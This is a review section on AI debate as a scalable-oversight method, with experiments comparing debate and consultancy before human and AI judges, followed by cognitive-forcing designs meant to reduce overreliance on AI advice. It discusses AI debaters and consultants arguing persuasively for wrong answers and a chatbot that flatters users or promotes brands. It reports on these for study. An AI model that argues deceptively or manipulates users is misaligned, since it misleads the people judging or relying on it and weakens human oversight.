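The Brier score doesn't measure whether people caught more of the AI's errors, and there is reason to doubt that they could in Kornowicz's experiment. The interface calculated the evidence with SHAP, which divides a model's output into a contribution from each characteristic. The contributions for and against add up to the model's estimate, even when the interface hides it. Someone who weighs them exactly as shown will therefore reach the model's answer, including when it is wrong.

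## Experiments with AI debate before human judges

Debate differs from an interface that shows one argument for each answer because each side can attack what the other has said, and the judge sees whether the reply is any good.

### The procedure turn by turn

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the basic game:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
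3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. The system that the judge picks wins, and the other loses.

In their example, two systems debate where the judge should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which is warmer. The first system objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one system has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to list everything that matters in choosing a holiday, because the systems pick out the points that decide it.

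In principle, a debate can settle questions too large for the judge to work through. Suppose one system states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the other says the figure is wrong. The first must give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the judge checks that they add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of those counts is false, and the opponent says which. They split that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge does about 20 additions and one primality test.

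Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory. Without an opposing debater to help, a judge who can only make quick checks can verify answers that come with a short proof (the class NP), such as Fok and Weld's example of a finished three-colouring. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can decide any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes (the class PSPACE). Debate is therefore meant for answers that no explanation could prove on its own.

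Debate rests on the premise that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent can expose its flaws. Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test in each setting. Their own test used programs as both the debaters and the judge. The judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Two debating programs then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The right digit won for 88.9% of images when the program arguing for the wrong digit had to name it in advance, and for 74.4% when that program could change its claim during the game.

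Irving and colleagues designed debate mainly for training AI systems and did not expect a finished product to need it for every question. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) examines its use in training. In their design, the systems choose their own answers and can even agree. In most experiments with human judges, the researchers instead assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. Because judges then see an opposing case every time, they learn nothing from the fact that there is one, and only the content of the arguments can help them.

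### What the premise asks of the judge

Debate requires the judge to recognise a good objection. Irving and colleagues worry that people may believe a false opening statement because it matches what they already think, and that no reply will change their minds. They suggest several remedies, including using a majority vote of several judges and picking judges who are better at the task. They also point out that people are bad at judging arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, where refuting one piece settles little.

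A debate can mislead a judge even when every statement in it is true. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that framing affects how people interpret true evidence, so a judge may verify the right fact and still draw a slanted conclusion from it.

### Consultancy as the usual comparison

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single consultant who argues for the right answer half of the time and a wrong one otherwise. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs. If raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the model may learn to sound right even when it is wrong. A consultant arguing for a false answer imitates a model that has learned to do this well.

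Comparing debate with consultancy also isolates the effect of having an opponent. In both, the judge chooses between the same two answers, each equally likely to be correct. Michael and colleagues gave the consultant twice the space of a single debater so that judges could read the same amount per round in both settings.

The situation is a familiar one. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, a person who questions one model before deciding whether to accept its answer is taking part in something with the structure of a consultancy. But an ordinary assistant is usually right more than half of the time, and nobody has told it which answer to defend. With the symbols from the accuracy formula, a consultancy judge's accuracy is

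½a + ½(1 − o)

so overreliance counts for as much as acceptance of right advice, and for much more than it would with a mostly accurate AI. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which used AI judges, concedes that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. In that study, whether debate beat a judge who simply answered the question depended on the task.

Debate can beat consultancy without helping judges. A persuasive consultant arguing for a wrong answer can make judges less accurate than they were alone, so debate may do better only because it misleads them less. To find out whether debate beats plain advice, researchers would need a group of judges who see the AI's own best answer, and the main experiments with human judges don't have one.

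### Early experiments with stories

The first experiments used difficult questions about short stories, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. People wrote the arguments, as AI systems would in later experiments. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) found that one argument for each answer did not make judges more accurate. A follow-up by the same group, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), added a round of counter-arguments. Judges had a few minutes with the story and saw relevant excerpts whether or not they saw the arguments. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly without the arguments and 72.2% with them, which was not a significant difference.

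Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge completely. Their 19 participants, most of them student debaters, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be verified quotations. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability given to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who is 90% sure of the right answer after two extra rounds scores about −0.25, and one who is 90% sure of the wrong answer scores −3.4, so overconfidence is expensive.

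Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the students as debater and consultant, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 quoted much less useful evidence than the students did. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

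In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that AI debaters clearly improved human judges' accuracy. They generated up to 16 versions of each argument with GPT-4-Turbo and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question. In a related test with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. As the premise predicts, persuasive skill helped the right side more when there was an opponent.

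These gains may come more from the quotations than from the arguments. A judge who hasn't read the story can do little better than guess, so any relevant passage helps. Parrish and colleagues gave the excerpts to both of their groups and found that the arguments didn't help. Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues report a group that saw only the quotations. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, an AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. On similar questions, a person who accepted such a model's answer would have been right slightly more often than one who read the debate.

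### Claims on which people already have a view

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on COVID-19, a subject on which people have prior beliefs, unlike the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. The researchers recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to decide whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne bacteria and viruses than surgical ones. The correct answers came from scientific papers. Judges gave a first answer, went through three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o, which cited sources and took questions, and then answered again. There were 448 sessions with one copy and 448 with two.

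| Judges | Consultancy: before, after | Debate: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4%, 60.0% | 63.2%, 70.1% |
| Mainstream | 63.4%, 55.9% | 64.2%, 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3%, 64.3% | 62.0%, 69.0% |

Debate improved both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues report that it helped mainstream judges most, based on its advantage over consultancy, which was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and a non-significant 4.7 points for sceptics (p = 0.2). These advantages differ because mainstream judges got worse with consultancy and sceptics got better. When a consultant argued against a correct first answer, 60.9% of sceptics kept it, compared with 39.5% of mainstream judges. People who generally accept scientific authority may have been easier to mislead with citations, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

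Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence than consultancy did, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 (lower is better). Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the judges' stated confidence was worse than that baseline after consultancy and only slightly better after debate.

Each session took about 11 minutes. The sessions came from a small number of people who each judged several claims, so they provide less information than 896 separate participants would. No group read the cited sources without the arguments, which leaves the same doubt as in the story experiments.

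### A larger experiment with one debate per person

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants in total. The questions were about ten technologies that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. In one case, participants chose between two statements about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s: that the United States banned them, or that it paid for exploratory research and gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each participant saw one debate or consultancy and answered before and after it.

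| What judges received | Number | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, same question afterwards | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | .028 |
| Debate, then confidence-weighted vote | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | .028 |

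The p-values are adjusted for the number of tests. Judges improved significantly after debate but not after consultancy, although consultancy raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

However, the debate group began at 41.3%, worse than guessing, and so had more room to improve than the consultancy group. Carro and colleagues tried to recruit equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about each technology, but 49% of the debate group held a false belief, compared with 40% of the consultancy group. The debate group's final score was 53 right answers out of 92, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 67%. That range includes both chance and the consultancy group's final score.

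It is fairer to ask how often people changed their minds in each direction. These counts follow from the published percentages.

| | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

After a debate, people were about three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one. After a consultancy, they were about equally likely to abandon either, as one would expect if they followed a consultant who was right half the time. If both groups had started at 50% accuracy and switched at these rates, they would have ended at 62% with debate and 49% with consultancy. The low starting point therefore exaggerates the result but does not fully explain it. Among people who began with a false belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% after a debate, which is still below chance.

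The result for related questions is much weaker. After reading a debate about flights in the 1970s, for example, a judge might have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy on these later questions was 58.4%, and the test against 50% gave p = 1.0. The 50.6% "before" figure comes from different questions, so the rise from it to 58.4% doesn't measure improvement. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because the final score was close to that of the group tested on the same question. But the interval for that difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, so the experiment was far too small to show whether it did.

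### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also tested Irving and colleagues' suggestion that several judges might be better than one. After the experiment, they formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate, so these judges never met. A vote that gave more weight to confident judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final score in the human experiments.

Most of that gain seems to come from the debate. In a pool of participants similar to those in the groups, single judges were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, so voting probably added only a few points. It can't add much with judges of this quality. If three independent judges are each right with probability q, their majority is right with probability

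q²(3 − 2q)

which turns 60% into 65%. It also turns 40% into 35%, so a vote makes a shared misconception worse. In groups where most members started with a false general belief, the confidence-weighted vote was right only 44.4% of the time after the debate.

Discussing the question with each other in a live chat after the debate did not improve participants' accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were more accurate, at 75%, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total.

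### Debate compared with just asking the AI

In the same study, the researchers also put the questions to five commercial AI models without any debate and without instructing them to hold particular beliefs. The models were right between 85% and 93% of the time. Someone who accepted every answer from Gemini 3 Flash would have got 93% right, compared with 57.6% for people who read the debates. Because the debaters had to defend both sides equally, readers couldn't see which side the model itself would pick, as they could have from a plain answer.

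This matters for ordinary overreliance, where the usual problem is an assistant that is mostly right but sometimes wrong. It doesn't refute the case for debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed for situations where nobody can assume that the AI's direct answer is its honest best one.

AI judges gained less from debate than people did, and the results varied by model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Models that already answer correctly without debate have little to gain from it, and debate can lead a weak model to abandon a correct answer.

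### When an opponent's objection helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate works. They used only AI judges, on programming problems and logic puzzles with solutions a computer could check. The judge could see the whole problem, so debate could not help the judge by revealing hidden evidence. Instead of assigning sides, they had one model propose its own solution and a second model, the critic, could agree or disagree with it. In their version of consultancy, the proposer also defended its own answer, which removed the unfair handicap of making a consultant argue for a wrong answer half of the time.

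Debate beat this stronger baseline for three of the five pairs of models tested. The gains ranged from 7 to 16 points on an accuracy score that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. The judges endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about the same share of right ones. In the terms used for human users, overreliance fell without a matching rise in under-reliance.

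The critic's freedom to agree probably explains much of this. When a critic objects mainly to wrong answers, its objection is evidence of an error. A debater told to oppose an answer would object even if the answer were right, so the objection alone isn't evidence of an error.

Debate made no difference for the other two pairs, because the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked less when they had a critic. In one pair, the judge model worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16% to 31% with one. Instead, it only summarised what the critic had said. Similarly, people in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment opened fewer documents after reading an explanation.

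One critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and letting the models rebut each other changed almost no verdicts. An interface might therefore get most of what debate offers by showing an answer with a single independent criticism. Elasky and colleagues present their conditions as a hypothesis because they tested five pairs of models and used no human judges. A designer can easily apply the hypothesis by measuring, before adding a critic, whether it finds errors that users miss.

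### Influences that have nothing to do with the truth

A debate is only as reliable as the judge's reasons for preferring one side. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied AI debates about detective stories with 369 participants. They found that presentation style shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

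Judges in this study were also right 63% of the time when the side naming the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the difference could have arisen because two stories were easier than the other two.

The evidence judges focused on mattered at least as much. Among the 242 who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This may be because more careful readers were more likely to mention physical evidence. Still, the pattern matches the experiments with explanations, in which people did better when they could check a claim against something.

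### Overreliance in the debate experiments

Most of these studies report accuracy or changes of belief rather than overreliance. A debate gives judges no single piece of advice to accept, so the nearest equivalent to overreliance is choosing the side with the wrong answer. Two of the studies give enough detail to compare how often judges did this with how often they accepted wrong advice from a consultant.

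| | Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Rahman and colleagues, AI debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer accepted from a consultant | 40% | 63% |
| Wrong answer chosen after a debate | 16% | 30% |
| Right answer accepted from a consultant | about 88% | 84% |
| Right answer chosen after a debate | 84% | 70% |
| Accuracy of consultant at which the two methods tie | 86% | 70% |

The 88% is based on the assumption that exactly half of the consultants had the right answer, and the last row on the assumption that judges would keep accepting right and wrong advice at the same rates from a more accurate consultant. Judges would probably accept more of both, which would favour the consultant when it is mostly right.

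Debate more than halved the acceptance of wrong answers in both studies. Some of Rahman and colleagues' judges already believed the wrong answer before the AI argued for it, so the AI did not cause all of these errors. When the consultant was wrong, the share of judges who agreed with it rose from 39% to 63%. In the debates, the share with the wrong answer fell from 37% to 30%.

Debate also made judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If either debater's answer is treated as the advice, judges who are right 70.1% of the time accept 70.1% of right advice and 29.9% of wrong advice. This gives a d′ of 1.05, up from 0.67 for their first answers. Consultancy barely changed d′, from 0.58 to 0.67, but moved c from about zero to −0.66, which means judges became more willing to agree with the consultant. The dissenting explanations and second opinions in earlier experiments mostly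 made people less willing to agree.

Debate also leads judges to reject right answers that a consultant would have persuaded them to accept. At the rates in Rahman and colleagues' study, a consultant who was right 80% of the time would leave judges 75% accurate, and one who was right 90% of the time would leave them 79% accurate. Debate would leave them 70% accurate in either case, because its two sides give judges no indication of how reliable the AI is. Judges who accepted every answer would be 80% and 90% accurate. For everyday advice from a mostly accurate assistant, a full debate with assigned sides therefore seems a poor choice unless accepting wrong answers is much more harmful than rejecting right ones. Debate makes more sense when the AI's accuracy is unknown or close to chance, or when there is reason to suspect that the AI is arguing in bad faith.

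Debate also depends on how carefully judges read. Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of the debates judges got wrong, the judge had missed a clear argument from the debater with the right answer. In 25%, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could respond to the other. Someone using an AI assistant at work has less reason to read to the end than these judges, who were motivated and knew that one debater was defending a wrong answer.

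## Experiments that delay or withhold the AI's advice

Explanations and debates help only people who read them carefully. Cognitive forcing tries to make people more careful by delaying the AI's advice or withholding some of it, so that they can't accept an answer as soon as a task appears.

### The idea behind cognitive forcing

The rationale comes from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast and automatic and uses rules of thumb. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and people use it sparingly because it takes effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation improves, rather than examining each explanation with System 2 as designers of AI explanations expect.

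The method comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis or have to rule out an alternative explicitly. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that these measures improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias in advance. Designers of AI interfaces have adapted the idea in several ways:

- People answer before they see the advice, so that the AI's answer can't act as an anchor.
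- People wait for the advice, which gives them time to form their own view.
- People see the advice only if they ask for it.
- People see only part of an explanation and have to work out the rest.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. For each meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten options. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of meals.

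Two plain designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also gave the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. There were three forcing designs. In one, participants answered first and could revise after seeing the suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they clicked a button to see it. Each participant did two blocks, each with a different design and 12 scored questions, and the AI was wrong on three of the 12.

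The table shows how people did at choosing the ingredient to remove. The first row is an estimate from the other published averages.

| | No AI | Plain designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

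When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points (p = 0.003) and raised the share of right answers by 19 points. With both kinds of design, people made a different mistake of their own in about a quarter of these cases. People apparently accepted right advice about five points less often with forcing, but Buçinca and colleagues did not test this difference, and it is small enough to be due to chance. Overall accuracy hardly changed and remained well below the AI's 75%.

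Forcing still balances benefit and harm better than the dissenting explanations in the hotel-review experiment, where people decided much as they would have without AI. In the forcing experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 41 points with the plain designs, and right advice raised it by about 32. Forcing reduced that loss by 19 points and that gain by only about five. At these rates, forcing would improve accuracy if the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. If the AI was right 90% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by two to three points.

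The trade-off may have been favourable partly because people could spot the AI's mistakes by comparing its explanation with the photograph. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and when the AI was wrong, the starchiest one was missing. Forcing people to think is more likely to help when they are able to detect the error.

The result is much weaker for the whole decision, including the replacement. The share of people who followed the AI's wrong suggestion in full fell from 30% to 26%, which was not significant, and overall accuracy was 35% with the plain designs and 33% with forcing. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether answering first, waiting or asking works best.

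### Face matching, with advice on request

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested the timing of advice with a much more accurate AI. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The advice came from a real face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the advice immediately for half of the pairs and could request it with a keypress for the other half. They requested it for 27% of those pairs. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. With advice on request, people did slightly worse when the AI was right (p = 0.049) and somewhat, but not significantly, better when it was wrong.

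People agreed with advice more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically. Kokje and colleagues infer that people asked when they were undecided and then tended to follow the advice. Giving advice only on request therefore seems to have reduced the AI's influence because people didn't see most of the advice. It doesn't seem to have made them more critical of the advice they did see.

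In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and could ask for a score showing how similar the faces were. They asked for the score in 13% of cases. When they did, they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, probably because they had asked when they already doubted the verdict. The scores didn't improve overall accuracy.

### Advice only after a disagreement

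The third face-matching experiment had 86 participants. In one condition, people answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it differed from their answer. They could then change their answer. The researchers had told them that a disagreement did not necessarily mean they were wrong.

This was a good way to combine two opinions. The published percentages imply that people's first answers were 88% accurate and their final answers 93%. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 59% of the time if it was right and 16% of the time if it was wrong. They told right advice from wrong far better than people did in the ten datasets pooled by Berger and colleagues, where the figures were 34% and 20%.

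The results are less favorable in the comparison with immediate advice. The table shows rates calculated from the published figures. They include every final answer that matched the AI's, even from people who never saw the advice because they already agreed with it.

| | Advice shown immediately | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched a right verdict | 94% | 96% |
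| Final answer matched a wrong verdict | 28% | 38% |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The difference in accuracy was not significant. Kokje and colleagues report less overreliance with conditional advice because they count only the cases in which the advice appeared. By that measure, people followed wrong advice in 0.9% of all decisions, compared with 2.1% when advice appeared immediately. But in another 1.9% of decisions, the person had independently made the same mistake as the AI, so no advice appeared and the person had no prompt to reconsider. In total, people made the same mistake as the AI in 2.8% of decisions with conditional advice, compared with 2.1% with immediate advice.

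Conditional advice interrupted people on only about 15% of pairs, which is a practical advantage. It could suit a task with many routine cases and an accurate AI, provided that the person and the AI rarely make the same mistakes.

### Answering first when people can't judge the answer

In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people 20 questions about meal planning for diabetes. Everyone answered each question alone and then again after seeing the AI's suggestion, which was right 77.5% of the time. The counts of changed answers are a useful test of answering first, although no group saw the advice immediately.

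People were no more likely to switch to the AI's suggestion when it was right than when it was wrong. They abandoned a right answer after a wrong suggestion in 94 of 203 cases (46%) and corrected a wrong answer after a right suggestion in 200 of 481 cases (42%). Their accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%, although accepting every suggestion would have raised it to 77.5%.

Committing to an answer evidently doesn't protect people who have no good way to tell which answer is better. People doing the face-matching task could look at the photographs again, but those unsure how a meal affects blood sugar had less information to help them decide.

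Chen, Luo and Sra then gave each participant one of six kinds of further support. Two were meant to make people reflect. One asked them questions about the AI's suggestion, and the other asked how confident they were. Neither significantly improved accuracy, but showing the AI's confidence did. With only 18 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

A different use of questions worked better in an experiment by Danry and colleagues, summarised in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026). When an AI framed its assessment of an argument as a question, people judged the arguments better than they did with an ordinary explanation or no feedback.

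### Showing part of an explanation

A partial explanation is a compromise between telling people everything and leaving them to work alone. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested partial explanations in two studies in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with either no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

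Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If people overrelied mainly because they didn't think enough, partial explanations should have worked better, since they leave a gap for people to fill. In these tasks, the missing part apparently helped people more when they could use it to check the answer than when its absence prompted them to think.

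These two studies don't rule out partial explanations in other settings, and they did not test rationales written by a language model. A full rationale of that kind can be equally persuasive for right and wrong answers, so withholding some of it might do less harm than hiding part of a path.

### Tests in which forcing failed

Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing designs with 373 people who made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, with recommendations from a biased AI. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, none of the designs reduced the effect of the AI's bias on their decisions, and the failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

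A related experiment suggests that withholding the recommendation may work better. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. When a biased AI recommended an action, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, people's decisions stayed as unbiased as they were without AI. But a useful AI has to change some decisions, and an experiment on bias can't show whether flags would preserve the benefit of good advice.

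Miller, who proposed evaluative AI, makes a related objection to forcing. Even when an interface delays the recommendation, any explanation still covers only the answer the machine chose, so people may think longer without considering the alternatives.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested forcing on 150 participants who used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation. The chatbot sometimes flattered them, promoted a brand or steered them in other ways. A separate program monitored the conversations and warned some participants when this happened.

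| | Followed the manipulative recommendations |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Warning | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written response | 63.0% |

The simple warning reduced compliance significantly. Compliance with the forcing version did not differ significantly from compliance with the simple warning or with no warning, so the experiment doesn't show that forcing made the warning worse, but it gives no reason to add forcing. Two other groups learned about manipulation before the conversation, and neither complied significantly less than people who had no warning. Because these figures cover only manipulative recommendations, the experiment can't show whether warnings also make people less likely to follow good advice.

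### Why forcing might work

Buçinca and colleagues think that forcing interrupts System 1 and makes people analyse the advice. Another explanation, based on the cost-benefit theory, is that forcing makes relying on the AI less convenient, so doing the task oneself becomes relatively more attractive.

The second explanation fits easily into the inequality from Holstein and colleagues. Suppose that getting the AI's advice costs w in time or annoyance, and people can avoid this cost by answering alone. They then accept the advice when

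P_AI ≥ P_H − (λ − w)/(γ + β)

In the earlier example, someone who would be right 95% of the time alone accepted advice from any AI that was right at least 55% of the time. If a delay is as unpleasant as losing 3 of the 10 points for a right answer, that threshold rises to 85%. If people instead answer before seeing the advice, they have already spent the effort λ, so it drops out of the inequality and they should switch only if they think the AI is more likely to be right than they are.

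Both explanations assume that people avoid mental effort. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies that found they do, across a wide range of tasks and people. That evidence supports the assumption but can't show which explanation is right.

The face-matching results favour the idea that people use advice less when they must request it because requesting takes effort. Having to press a single key was enough to make people do without advice on most pairs, and they did not scrutinise the advice they requested any more closely. The success of full explanations over partial ones also fits an account based on effort, because full explanations make the advice easier to check. The experiment that framed assessments as questions fits better with the idea that people need a prompt to think.

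The meal experiment fits either explanation. People who examined the AI's list of ingredients would have caught more of its errors, but so would people who ignored the list and worked out the answer themselves. Participants rated the task about equally difficult with plain and forcing designs (2.86 and 2.84 out of 5), although under either explanation forcing should have taken more effort.

Several experiments could separate them more cleanly:

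- Researchers could combine forcing with explanations that do or don't contain a visible fault. If forcing makes people analyse the advice, it should help more when there is a fault to find. If people simply do the task themselves, the explanation should make little difference.
- An interface could make accepting advice tedious without prompting thought, for example by requiring people to copy out a code. If this worked as well as a pause for thought, cost would be the likelier reason.
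- A delay that nobody can skip costs the same whether people accept the advice or answer alone, so w cancels out. Any benefit would have to come from what people do while they wait.

Researchers also lack a simple way to measure the thinking itself, as Fischer and Schraffenberger point out in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, which proposes a questionnaire. Learning may be a better sign that people thought about the advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite work by Gajos and Mamykina in which people retained knowledge only when they had actively considered the AI's recommendations. If forcing makes people analyse advice, they should do better afterwards on similar tasks without AI.

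### Time and dislike

A 30-second wait on each decision adds six minutes to every 12 decisions, even though the AI is right in most of them. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) note in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that doctors in emergency rooms need help that makes them faster as well as more accurate. Routine delays are poorly suited to such work.

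Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but their data only partly support this. On five-point scales, people rated forcing designs as more complex than plain ones (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the AI slightly less with forcing (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither of these two differences was significant. Ratings didn't differ significantly between the three forcing designs.

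The claim rests mainly on correlations across participants. Those who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. But those who liked it more also did worse at choosing the ingredient when the AI was right, which overreliance can't explain. People who found the task hard may just have been more grateful for help.

### Who benefits

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants at the median score on a short questionnaire about need for cognition. Each cell in the table gives the figure for plain designs first and forcing designs second, and both figures cover only cases where the AI was wrong.

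| | Lower need for cognition | Higher need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient | 50%, 37% | 77%, 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient | 9%, 26% | 8%, 29% |
| Got the whole decision right | 3%, 6% | 2%, 11% |

The researchers conclude that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy thinking and could widen the gap between the two groups. The results for the whole decision support this, since only the people who enjoy thinking improved significantly. For the choice of ingredient, though, both groups improved significantly and by similar amounts. The researchers also tested each group separately, and a significant result in only one group doesn't show that the effects differ.

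People with a higher need for cognition trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the plain ones, while the ratings of people with a lower need for cognition hardly changed. Although the first group enjoys thinking, they may have resented the interface for interfering with how they chose to do it.

### Repeated use

De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most experiments on forcing last a single session. The meal experiment, for example, took about 15 minutes. Someone who uses an AI system every day might learn to think before accepting its advice, or to enter a quick guess and look at something else during the delay.

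Research on security warnings gives some reason to expect the second outcome. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that people stop paying attention to repeated warnings, although varying the warnings' appearance slows this. People also ignore warnings more when they interrupt another task. But interfaces that briefly blocked a risky action made people two to three times as likely to make an informed decision. *Who Does What?* mentions similar alert fatigue among physicians and notes that, in some studies, forcing made automation bias worse.

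Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. That would save time and might keep people from ignoring it, but the system would have to predict both when the AI is likely to be wrong and whether this user could do better. The conditional advice in the face-matching experiment used disagreement instead of such a prediction, so it missed every case in which the person and the AI made the same mistake.

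## Field experiments and studies of professionals

Experiments run in a single online session leave out many of the conditions under which professionals make decisions. A doctor or a grant reviewer has training, has other cases waiting and may have to answer for a mistake. Each of these could change how well an explanation works. Training gives people knowledge to check the AI's reasoning against, but they may skip the check when they have a long queue. Accountability could make them more careful, or it could make them more likely to follow a recommendation because they can blame it afterwards.

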